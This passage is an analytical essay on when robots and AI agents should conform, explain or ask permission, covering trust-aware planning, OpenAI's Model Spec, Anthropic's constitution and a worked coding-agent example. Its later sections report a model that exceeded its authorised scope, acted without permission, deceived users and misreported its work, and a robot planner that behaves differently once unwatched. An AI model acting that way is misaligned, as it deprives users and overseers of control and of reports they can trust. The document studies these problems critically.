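This finding matters for any agent that follows its own best plan, because its departures from the expected plan are choices. The explanation in the experiment removed the participant's uncertainty about why the partner took that route, but it also revealed that the partner had put speed ahead of her safety. As with the robot that broke light bulbs to darken a room, understanding the reason does not remove the objection. (The hazard in the experiment made the choice look worse, and a harmless detour might leave no trust to repair.)

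Explanations also work better when they sound believable coming from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie that comes with $2. Without a good reason for the offer, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. In earlier experiments, the robot explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends, a reason that would be sensible from a person but is absurd from a robot. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations reduce these suspicions. Apologies may not help much. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors*, a 2024 study of robot navigation, people rated explanations that cited constraints highly and apologetic ones poorly.

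When the disagreement is about values, a justification may help more than an explanation alone. Suppose the rescue robot drives past a room where someone is calling for help. It could explain the cause of its action by saying that it had detected gas further along the corridor. To justify the action, it would also cite the norm it followed, saying that the people near the gas were in greater danger and that its duty was to reach them first.

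*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. These people still blamed the robot for that choice but credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

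That result gives designers a reason to have robots state their priorities, but a justification that restores trust even among people who disagree with a decision may also restore it when the decision was wrong. The commander therefore needs to be able to hear the robot's priorities and change them before it reaches the next room.

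## Dealing with the same person repeatedly

The figures for the journey from P1 to P17 cover a single trip. If the robot makes the trip every day, it incurs the conformity cost each time, whereas a commander who remembers an explanation needs to hear it only once. An explanation that isn't worth giving for one trip can therefore be worth giving if the robot will repeat the trip for a month.

### Spreading the cost of an explanation

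At a price of 100 per message, the robot's cheapest option for a single trip is the door at P8, which costs 100 in actions and needs one message. Its best route costs 80 in actions and needs two. Suppose the door swings shut after each trip and the commander remembers what she hears. Over $n$ trips, the door route then costs $100n + 100$ and the best route costs $80n + 200$. The extra message saves 20 a trip, so it pays when

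$$20n > 100,$$

that is, from the sixth trip on. At a price of $c$ per message, it pays once $n$ is above $c/20$.

After the first encounter, only the part of the conformity cost that recurs should count. If the door stays open after the first trip, later trips cost 90 because the robot no longer has to open it. The extra message then saves 20 on the first trip and 10 on each later one, so it isn't worth sending unless there are at least ten trips. Likewise, a robot that clears rubble to match the commander's expectations doesn't have to clear it again the next day.

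The robot may not know how many trips it will make. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier deciding whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how often she will use them. A safe rule is to rent until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy. Here the robot would use the door for five trips, at an extra cost of 100, and send the extra message before the sixth. If there is a sixth trip, the robot's total cost is 300 more than that of the actions on its best route, with 100 from using the door and 200 from the two messages. With perfect foresight, it would have sent both messages at the start, and the extra cost would have been only 200. The rule therefore never adds more than 100 to the lowest possible cost.

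Forgetting raises the price. Suppose that before each later trip there is a probability $f$ that the commander has forgotten about the passage from P2 to P3, and that the robot notices and tells her again. The best route is then worth explaining when

$$20n > 100 + 100f(n - 1).$$

If $f$ is 10%, the explanation is worthwhile from the tenth trip onward. If $f$ is 20% or more, it is never worthwhile, because the expected burden of reminding her is at least as large as the saving.

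The building can change too. If there is a 25% chance after each trip that the passage from P2 to P3 closes for good, the robot can expect to use it only four times, which saves 80 and isn't enough to justify the message. The break-even chance is again 20%. After a closure, the commander also still believes what the robot told her, which is now false. If she might send a team that way, the robot has to send a correction, however much effort that takes.

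Facts about the robot usually last longer than facts about a damaged building. The Fetch will need to tuck its arm again tomorrow, so telling its owner about that is more useful than telling her about a passage that may collapse tonight. The benefit also depends on her staying. If a new commander takes over after every four trips, the robot has to explain itself to each one, and at 100 per message it should keep using the door.

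### Trust as part of the plan

A supervisor who has worked with a robot for a while may stop watching it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) presents a planner that accounts for this. The robot does what the supervisor expects while trust is low, then switches to its own best plans once the supervisor trusts it enough to leave it alone or let it finish.

The planner divides trust into levels, numbered from the lowest. At level $i$ the supervisor watches a task with probability $\omega(i)$, which falls as trust rises. If she watches and sees something unexpected, she may stop the robot, and she does so sooner when her trust is low. The robot knows her current level, for instance because it asks her, and chooses one of three plans for each task:

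- A perfectly explicable plan, which looks best to her from the start or after an explanation. It costs the robot the most.
- A balanced plan, which leaves some surprise in exchange for a lower cost.
- The robot's own best plan, with no explanation.

After a perfectly explicable plan, trust rises one level. After any other plan, the result depends on whether she was watching. If she wasn't, she learns only that the robot finished the job, and trust rises one level. If she was, trust stays the same with probability $p$ and otherwise falls one level, where $p$ is higher for plans closer to her expectations. The overall probabilities are

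$$P(\text{up}) = 1 - \omega(i), \quad P(\text{same}) = \omega(i)\,p, \quad P(\text{down}) = \omega(i)(1 - p).$$

At the top level, trust has nowhere to rise, so it stays the same instead.

The cost of a plan $\pi$ at level $i$ also depends on whether she watches:

$$C(i, \pi) = (1 - \omega(i))\, C_e(\pi) + \omega(i)\, C_w(\pi).$$

$C_e$ is the cost of carrying out the plan, including any explanation. $C_w$ is the cost when she watches, which for a surprising plan includes the steps the robot takes before she stops it and a penalty for the unfinished task. The planner then looks for the choice at each level that minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of later ones:

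$$V(i) = \min_{\pi} \Big[ C(i, \pi) + \gamma \sum_j P(j \mid i, \pi)\, V(j) \Big].$$

$V(i)$ is the lowest total cost the robot can expect from level $i$ onwards, and $\gamma$ sets how much future costs count. A robot that gives future costs more weight will accept higher costs now to gain trust.

In a version of the Mars rover problem with four trust levels, the rover did what the human expected at the first three levels and followed its own best plan at the fourth. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did as expected.

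### The experiment with supervisors

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the policy on 79 students, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. Before each round, the participant chose between watching the robot and labelling pictures for 100 extra points. A completed task earned 100 points and a failed one lost 200, but a participant who was watching could stop the robot and receive 50 points instead.

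With these payoffs, labelling earns $300q - 100$ points on average, where $q$ is the chance that the robot will succeed. Watching earns an average of $50 + 50q$ if the person stops every failing run in time. Labelling is therefore better than watching when the person can trust the robot to succeed more than 60% of the time.

After every round, participants rated the robot's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust. The average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, set their trust level, and each level had its own task. The participants' maps differed from the robot's, so the shortest route they could see was never the robot's optimal route.

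| Trust level | Cost of expected plan | Cost of robot's best plan | Trust-aware robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 6 | Expected |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | Expected |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | Best |
| 4 (highest) | 500 | 19 | Best |

The researchers compared this trust-aware robot with one that always conformed, one that always followed its best plan, and one that picked between the two at random. By the last round, average trust was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always followed its best plan. Trust rose significantly between the first and last rounds only for the trust-aware robot and the one that always conformed. It rose faster for the one that always conformed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

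The trust-aware robot's total cost over ten rounds averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always conformed. These totals count the robot's actions and about three minutes of a participant's time for each round of watching. Watching can have added at most about 30 to either total. Most of the gap must come from the fourth task, where the expected plan has a cost of 500. A robot that won a participant's trust by conforming received that task repeatedly, and six runs of it add up to 3,000.

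A robot that ignored trust and conformed only when that added little to its task costs would also have conformed on the first two tasks and refused on the fourth. The experiment had no such robot, so it can't show how much of the saving came from tracking trust. In calculations, Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the order of the tasks, how often the human watched and the weight on future costs. Most settings gave the same policy, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on the chosen task costs.

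There are also two reasons to be cautious about the statistics. First, the researchers excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. The reported test results imply that this removed about 27 of the 79 participants, including eight of the 18 who had the always-conforming robot. People who trust a robot watch it less, so the exclusions may have removed the most trusting participants, and more of them from some groups than from others. Second, the printed averages and standard deviations for cost give a test statistic between 3 and 4, not the reported 9.63. The difference is still significant, but at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.

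The data support the planner's assumption that people watch a robot less when they trust it more. From the groups without the trust-aware robot, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that participants watched 72% of the time at the lowest trust level, and 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at the next three. Suppose trust drops one level whenever the supervisor sees a surprising plan. If the robot followed its best plan at the third level, it would then lose trust 52% of the time and gain it 48% of the time. At the top level, the supervisor would not see the plan 77% of the time.

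### Trust without explanation

The robot in the experiment never explained itself. The planner allows for explanations, but it treats a plan the supervisor expected and a plan she accepts after an explanation as having the same effect on trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether people respond to both in the same way. A plan she expected gives her no new information, while an explanation could reassure her that the robot has good reasons or remind her how little she knows about it.

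More importantly, the planner treats tasks as independent, so nothing she learns during one carries over to the next. A robot using it would have to give the same explanation each time, and would miss the benefit that starts with the sixth trip on the rescue map. To include memory, the planner would have to track her mental model as well as her trust. With four trust levels and ten facts that she may or may not know, it would need 4,096 states instead of four.

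Memory would also change how the robot uses trust. The trust-aware robot conforms early on, which confirms the supervisor's false beliefs about the map. She comes to trust it partly because it keeps doing what she expects from her map. Once she trusts it enough to label pictures instead of watching, it does something else. If she looks up and sees this, she will learn that its earlier behaviour misled her about how it works. An explanation in the first few rounds would give her a better reason to stop watching, and the robot could follow its best plan whether she watched or not.

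The planner also assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct, so that an unwatched robot does no harm. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge that this may be false. They suggest making the robot uncertain about its model and adding a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, so that it has a reason not to win complete trust. The size of that penalty would determine how often someone is watching when the robot makes a mistake.

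### When people take advantage of a predictable robot

Trust-aware planning assumes that the supervisor wants the robot to succeed, but on the road, another driver may want the same gap. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that repeatedly tries to merge in front of the same human driver in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. If the car always gives way, she learns that she can refuse to let it in.

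Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges against each of three controllers. The first yielded predictably, and participants became less likely to yield to it over time. The second was deliberately hard to predict, which made participants more cautious. The third switched between the two behaviors, becoming unpredictable when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or when the participant seemed to expect it to yield.

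| Controller | Trust (1–7) | Comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 |

These are median ratings. Participants yielded to the switching car about as much as to the unpredictable one and trusted it slightly more, but both cars rated well below the predictable one.

A car that was both predictable and firm might have avoided the trade-off, but Mun and colleagues tested one only in simulation, not with human drivers. It did no better than the car that gave way, but that result was close to inevitable because they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever it was sure what the robot would do. The study is good evidence that repeated yielding encourages people to act aggressively, but much weaker evidence that a robot has to be unpredictable to prevent this. In either case, a commander has little reason to exploit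 her own robot.

### Revealing new abilities gradually

A robot can change overnight, for example through a software update, without its owner's mental model of it changing. It may then have manoeuvres that she has never seen, and Chakraborti and colleagues recommend that it introduce these a few at a time.

They don't give a schedule, but their rule for balancing plans and explanations suggests one:

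1. Set a limit on the number of corrections for each encounter.
2. Within that limit, choose the corrections that save the most conformity cost over the coming tasks.
3. Give those corrections, then follow the cheapest plan that looks best to the owner after hearing them.
4. Update the estimate of her mental model and repeat at the next encounter.

The order in which the robot explains new manoeuvres can matter more than how quickly it explains them. Suppose the update includes three manoeuvres that would save 6, 3 and 1 minutes a day, and the robot explains one each morning and then starts using it. If it starts with the most useful, it wastes 4 minutes on the first day and 1 on the second, for a total of 5. If it starts with the least useful, it wastes 9 and then 6, for a total of 15. Hiding all three would waste 10 minutes every day.

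Some corrections are useful only together. The best route for the robot that had to photograph a spot in a damaged building used two new openings. Telling the commander about one opening doesn't help until she knows about the other, so a robot that judged each correction by its immediate benefit would never mention either. The robot has to compare whole sets of corrections or plan several encounters ahead.

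An agent can do some of this teaching without messages. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, people often demonstrate a skill instead of describing it. A home robot could first use a new manoeuvre when its owner is in the room and nothing fragile is nearby.

Partial disclosure can mislead her even when everything the robot says is true. If it announces one new manoeuvre, she may reasonably conclude the rest of its behaviour hasn't changed. The robot can prevent this by saying at the start that the update added several abilities, which it will introduce over the next week. She can then ask about the others if she needs to, for example before leaving a child alone with it.

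### Changing the environment

A robot can conform by changing its plan, or explain itself to change a person's mental model. A designer can also change the place where the robot works so that the plan people expect is the best one. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot waiter that carries food from a kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't, so it goes around them and would have to explain why to every new customer. If two barriers are placed between the tables, customers will expect it to go around.

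The designer chooses a set of changes $\xi$ to minimise

$$w_S \, \frac{1 - \lambda^T}{1 - \lambda} \, S(\xi) + w_D \, C(\xi) + w_C \, T \, c(\xi).$$

$T$ is the number of tasks. $S(\xi)$ is the average surprise the first time someone sees the robot's most explicable plan, $C(\xi)$ is the one-off cost of the changes, and $c(\xi)$ is the average cost of that plan to the robot. The three weights set how much each part counts.

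The fraction in the first term accounts for people getting used to odd behaviour. On average, each repetition causes $\lambda$ times as much surprise as the one before. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, ten tasks cause about 6.5 times as much surprise as one, and the total never exceeds 10 times as much, however many tasks there are. But people can get used to behaviour without understanding it. A regular customer may stop noticing the robot's detour and still believe it could pass between the tables.

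In the restaurant, Kulkarni and colleagues considered six possible barriers, which give 64 designs. With a weight of 1 on surprise and 30 on the cost of changes, their program added no barriers for a single visit and the two barriers for ten. To see why, suppose that each barrier costs one unit, so two have a weighted cost of 60, and that together they prevent 20 units of surprise on the first visit. They aren't worth building for one visit, but they are for four, because the surprise they prevent then adds up to about 69. If they prevented less than 6 units on the first visit, they would never be worth building, because the surprise prevented over all visits could not reach 60.

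More tasks do not always make a change more worthwhile. The barriers added no work for the robot, since it couldn't use the gap anyway. In a delivery problem called Driverlog, people wrongly thought that the robot could load and unload a truck wherever the driver was. The available changes required the driver to get out first, which made the work easier to follow but added actions to every delivery. Over ten tasks, the chosen changes reduced surprise by 39% and raised the plan's cost by 15%, a small net gain. In a further test on one Driverlog problem, when planning for 50 tasks, the program made no changes at any of the four weights on surprise that the researchers tried. This is because the extra actions would be repeated in every task, while people would become less surprised over time even without the changes.

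The rescue map allows the same kind of change. If a crew clears the passage from P16 to P17, the route the commander expects becomes usable. It is shorter than the robot's current best route, and the robot can take it without sending any messages. With each message counted as 100, the lowest total cost for one trip is currently 200. The new route's cost is below 80, so clearing the passage is worthwhile on the first trip if it adds 120 or less, and from the fifth trip on if it adds 200 or less.

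A change to the environment works for everyone who comes in, including people who have never met the robot. In this respect it resembles a sign, an explanation that the designer makes once and many people read. Some of the changes that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, such as a ban on diagonal moves in part of a grid, would in practice mean notifying people of a rule.

But a physical change also affects people whom the objective leaves out. Its third term counts only the robot's costs, to guard against changes like putting the robot in a cage, which Kulkarni and colleagues note would make it perfectly explicable but useless. The barriers between the tables add nothing to the costs of a robot that never used the gap, but a human waiter carrying hot soup now has to walk around them too.

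## Making the choice in language-model assistants

Planners work from two explicit models, one of the agent's situation and one of what the person believes about it. A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is given neither when someone asks it to book a trip or repair a program. It has to infer the person's expectations from the request, the conversations and files it can see, and how people usually do that kind of job.

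### What carries over from planning

A language-model assistant faces the same basic problem when it finds out something the user doesn't know, and what she expects it to do turns out to be a poor choice or impossible. The differences between an expectation, a preference, an instruction and a permission matter even more here, because one short request can contain all four.

The guarantees a planner can give do not carry over to language-model assistants. A planner can check that a person who has heard its corrections could not think of a better plan. An assistant cannot list the plans a user might think of, so it can only guess whether its explanation will satisfy her. The reasons it gives may also differ from the ones that produced its choice.

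An assistant can write a page of explanation in seconds and a large change to a program in minutes, but the user needs much longer to read either. Her attention is the scarce resource, and questions, explanations and unexpected changes all use it up. If she runs five coding agents that each ask six questions an hour, and each answer takes her two minutes, she will spend the whole hour answering.

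Software agents also tend to have access to more than they are permitted to use. A coding agent that can edit one file in a project can usually edit all of them, often with no physical barrier like the locked door that would stop a robot. Its restraint then depends on how it interprets the request and what its developer has taught it about limits.

### OpenAI's guidance

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also concedes that its current models do not fully meet the Spec's standards. The Spec is therefore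 much stronger evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that the same framework covers incomplete instructions, where an agent has to fill in the missing details itself while controlling side effects in the real world.

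Filling in details means guessing what the user expects, and OpenAI wants the guess to be visible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her so and lets her correct it.

The model may also think that the user is making a mistake. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that concern while she can still act on it, but it must leave the choice to her and not treat its forecast of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

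Several examples concern whether a model should ask before acting. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check that she means to make an exception. If she orders cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking. In another example, the model may pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking, but it must stop if the supplier's bank details have changed since last month. The amount matters less than signs that the user may not have meant the permission to cover this case, so the model should ask about even a $50 bill if the bank details are new.

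In the October 2025 Spec, which predates the current version, OpenAI (2025) already told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

OpenAI also expects the model to report what it failed to do. Clubic describes a user who wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means possible. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask the user whether she is willing to pay. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that the version of 18 August had already added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clearer guidance on false premises in a user's request.

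In October, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from "root" level, where only OpenAI can change it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the move, though he also reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The new level makes sense for side effects on the user's own files, but it is harder to defend when they affect colleagues who took no part in the conversation.

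### How Anthropic's approach differs

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The document covers Anthropic's general models, and some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The summary, *Claude's new constitution*, distinguishes three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Anthropic may also issue narrower guidelines, for example on how Claude should work with particular tools. It wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, but to recognise that their deeper purpose is for Claude to behave safely and ethically.

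Both companies therefore distinguish between the parties who give instructions, but they differ in how they prepare a model for what those instructions leave open. thezvi describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as a document about character and virtue. The October update removed or cut back passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he thinks widened this difference.

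Rules and judgement each have a weakness for a user with a coding agent. A rule such as "stop if the bank details change" is easy to test, and she can rely on it when deciding how closely to watch the agent. But it doesn't cover a bill that has the right bank details and arrives twice. An agent with good judgement might notice the duplicate without a rule about duplicates, but she can't know in advance that it will. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in degree, since OpenAI also asks for judgement and Anthropic's guidelines work much like rules. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, which makes them little help with difficult cases.

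### A one-line fix that needs five files

The choice is harder when a user asks for a small fix and the agent finds a larger problem behind it. Suppose a woman who runs an online shop in Athens tells a coding agent, "Some invoices show the wrong date. It's a one-line fix in the invoice page." The agent finds that the program saves order times in UTC, which is two hours behind Athens in winter, so an order placed at 1 a.m. on 4 March is dated 3 March. The invoice page, the emailed receipts, the refund check and the monthly report all use that date. Changing one line would correct the invoice page, but correcting the date everywhere would mean changing five files, the one that saves orders and the four that read them.

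**Estimating the expectation.** When the user says "it's a one-line fix", she could be stating a belief about where the fault lies or limiting what the agent may change. Her wording suggests a belief, which the agent can correct. "Change only that line, we release tonight" would have set a limit that only she could lift. A request like hers normally also lets the agent read other files and run tests, but it doesn't clearly allow the agent to rewrite the refund check.

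**Testing whether it is feasible.** The agent can make the edit she expects, but that edit won't give the shop correct dates as she expects, and following her words more closely won't change that.

**Comparing the options.** The main consideration is how much of her attention each option takes. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to review the larger change, 2 minutes to read an explanation of it, and 5 minutes to deal with an interrupting question. A one-line patch and a note take her 2 minutes together. If she then wants the larger change as well, requesting it takes another 3 minutes. If the agent makes the larger change and she doesn't want it, she spends 4 minutes having it undone and checking the patch instead.

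| Option | Her time if she wants the larger change | Her time if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch with a note | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Larger change with an explanation | 22 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Stop and ask | 25 minutes | 6 minutes |

Let $p$ be the probability that she wants the larger change. The expected times are $2 + 23p$ for the patch, $6 + 16p$ for the larger change and $6 + 19p$ for asking. The patch is fastest when $p$ is below about 0.57 and the larger change is fastest when $p$ is above that, so asking is never the fastest option.

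**Choosing.** The table leaves out the patch's effect on her customers. Before the patch, the invoice and the refund check both used 3 March. Afterwards, the invoice shows 4 March but the refund check still counts from 3 March, so a customer who trusts his invoice could miss the refund deadline by a day. If the agent's edits go live at once, it should ask her first. If they wait for her review, as in many software projects, it should make the patch and put the question in its note, which saves her an interruption. It should not make the larger change unasked in either case, even if $p$ is 0.9, because she asked for a correction to the invoice page and the larger change affects how her shop handles refunds.

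The agent's explanation to the user might read: "The invoice page now shows the right date, but please don't release it yet. Refund deadlines still count from the old date, so some customers could lose a day. Fixing that means changing four more files. Shall I go ahead?" This reports what the agent did and left undone, and corrects the one false belief that matters for the user's decision. She doesn't need to hear about UTC unless she asks.

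The agent could also make the larger change on a separate branch, a copy of the code that doesn't affect the shop until someone merges it. She could then judge the change itself instead of a description. This still uses computing time she may be paying for and gives her more to read, so it suits a change to five files better than a change to fifty.

When an agent asks a user whether it may fix a date fault in the refund code, she may reply, "Yes, and fix date problems anywhere in this project from now on." The agent can then fix later date faults without asking. It should keep her exact words, because a summary like "may edit the refund code" would cover far more than she agreed to. If she has instead approved ten such fixes one at a time, she will probably approve the next. That is a good reason for the agent to ask whether she wants to give standing permission, but it shouldn't treat her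 past approvals as if she already had.

### Reversibility and expertise

Programmers usually keep code under version control, which stores every earlier version, so the agent can undo an edit to five files with one command. But once the edited program has run, restoring the old code won't undo what the program did, such as emailing a thousand of the shop's receipts with a new mistake in them.

Suppose the repair also has to rewrite the dates of 40,000 past orders, and there is no backup. If the agent has a 2% chance of garbling them and the user would need ten hours to reconstruct them, the expected loss is 12 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes a question takes. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is 3 minutes, less than the question takes, but the agent should still ask because the records belong to her and she only mentioned an invoice page.

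The user's expertise affects both what her words mean and what she can check. If she wrote the program, the assistant should give some weight to her phrase "one-line fix", because she may know, for example, that a colleague is replacing the order system next week, which would make the larger repair pointless. She can also read the five files and catch an error.

If she can't read code, the phrase is probably a guess and tells the agent little about where the fault is. But she can't review the larger change either, so it would take her 2 minutes instead of 22 and would seem worthwhile only because nobody was checking it. The agent should ask about effects she understands, such as "Should refunds count from the date on the invoice?" If it asks whether it may "normalise timestamps across modules" and she says yes, she has agreed to something she couldn't assess.

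### Why permission is not a cost

In the table, asking never takes less of the user's time than making the larger change and explaining it, so an agent that only minimised her time would never ask first. A designer could add a penalty for acting without permission, but a large enough saving of time would outweigh it, as with a penalty for lying. Suppose the penalty equals 100 minutes and the user is asleep for the next eight hours. Waiting for her answer would delay the job by 480 minutes, so an agent that weighs the delay against the penalty will go ahead without asking.

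It is safer to treat permission as a limit. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the user has authorised, the agent chooses

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{A}} \; cost(x),$$

and compares costs only within that set. Asking her is how the agent can enlarge the set.

Explaining an unauthorised act does not authorise it, because the user has to give permission beforehand. Even if she likes the result and keeps it, she had no chance to refuse. An agent that treated later approval as equal to permission would have a reason to act first and explain afterwards.

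A limit also protects her when the agent is wrong. For example, the shop's accountant might rely on the UTC dates without the agent noticing. The agent's estimate of the benefit would be just as high as if it were right, so weighing the benefit wouldn't protect her. If she knows the agent will stay within what she allowed, she also needs to check only that part of the project.

OpenAI takes much the same position in one of the Spec's examples. Clubic describes a business trip to London for which the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. The model may not then exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. According to thezvi, the new version also warns against getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. For example, a coding agent that may not edit the refund check shouldn't ask another agent to edit it.

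One objection is that no request lists everything it permits. An agent that needed express permission to open each file would be useless. It has to interpret what a request covers and can be wrong, so it still needs to calculate. If it is 95% sure that she would regard a shared file as part of the job, and the edit is easy to undo, it can reasonably edit the file and tell her. But 95% isn't enough to justify overwriting her only copy of the orders. In both cases the agent is weighing its doubt about what she allowed, not how much it would gain by ignoring her.

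Emergencies are harder to handle. Suppose the agent sees a faulty program deleting orders while the user is asleep, after she told it to change only the invoice page. If it keeps to that limit, she loses the orders, and the reasons for the limit don't make the loss any smaller. A designer can prepare for such cases by asking the user to agree in advance to a narrow exception. For example, she might allow the agent to pause any program that is deleting data, since a pause is easy to reverse, but not to repair the data.

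### Measuring scope, questions and reports

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model partly because it did not keep to such limits. The company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had trouble with "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done.

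Overstepping and failing to admit it make each other worse. If an agent oversteps in 10 of 100 tasks and admits it in nine, one overstep stays hidden from the user. If it admits only five, five stay hidden, and the user has less reason to believe its reports on the other tasks.

In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means giving up when a task runs into obstacles. The developer has to make this trade-off, because training that punishes overstepping can produce a model that stops at every small obstacle, while training that rewards persistence can produce one that ignores limits. An agent in the middle of a task still should not go beyond what the user has permitted in order to finish it. OpenAI judged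 GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release even though it had improved on laziness.

The news reports give no failure rates for these tests, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped or how far it fell short of its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Releasebot's notes on that release, in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention better results on demanding tasks and fewer output tokens, but give no figures for staying within scope or reporting honestly.

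The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured one extreme kind of overstepping. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. The attacks were simulated and affected no real systems. The finding suggests that a newer model can overstep more than an older one, but a shop owner can't use it to estimate how often a coding agent will edit the wrong file.

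Thezvi reports that OpenAI's October Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Under that rule, the lack of real stakes does not excuse the model for such results.

OpenAI has also built a general test of whether its models follow the Spec, presented in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since then, so results from the original test would not cover the newest guidance. Outside evidence is also patchy. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's procedures, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence.

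If an evaluation measured only overstepping, an agent that asks about everything would score best. Suppose 20 of 100 coding tasks call for a change outside the request, and each question takes the user 5 minutes to answer.

| Agent | Unauthorised changes | Needless questions | Time spent on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 20 | 0 | 0 minutes |
| Always asks | 0 | 80 | 500 minutes |
| Asks in 18 of the 20 tasks and 10 of the others | 2 | 10 | 140 minutes |

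A test that counted only unauthorised changes would give its best score to an agent that always asks before acting, though few people would put up with such an agent for long. Researchers need to report needless questions as well as unauthorised changes, and to say how serious each change was, because two deleted databases are worse than 20 stray edits to comments.

Researchers also need to check what the agent told the user. For coding agents much of this is easy, because version control records every changed line and researchers can compare that record with the agent's final message. To check claims about work outside the code, such as tests the agent says it ran, they also need a log of its commands. ImpossibleBench, which gives agents contradictory programming tasks, showed that letting them hand a task back can change how they behave. A test of whether agents stay within scope should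 offer the same option. Otherwise, it will count some cases as overstepping even though the agent had no way to ask.
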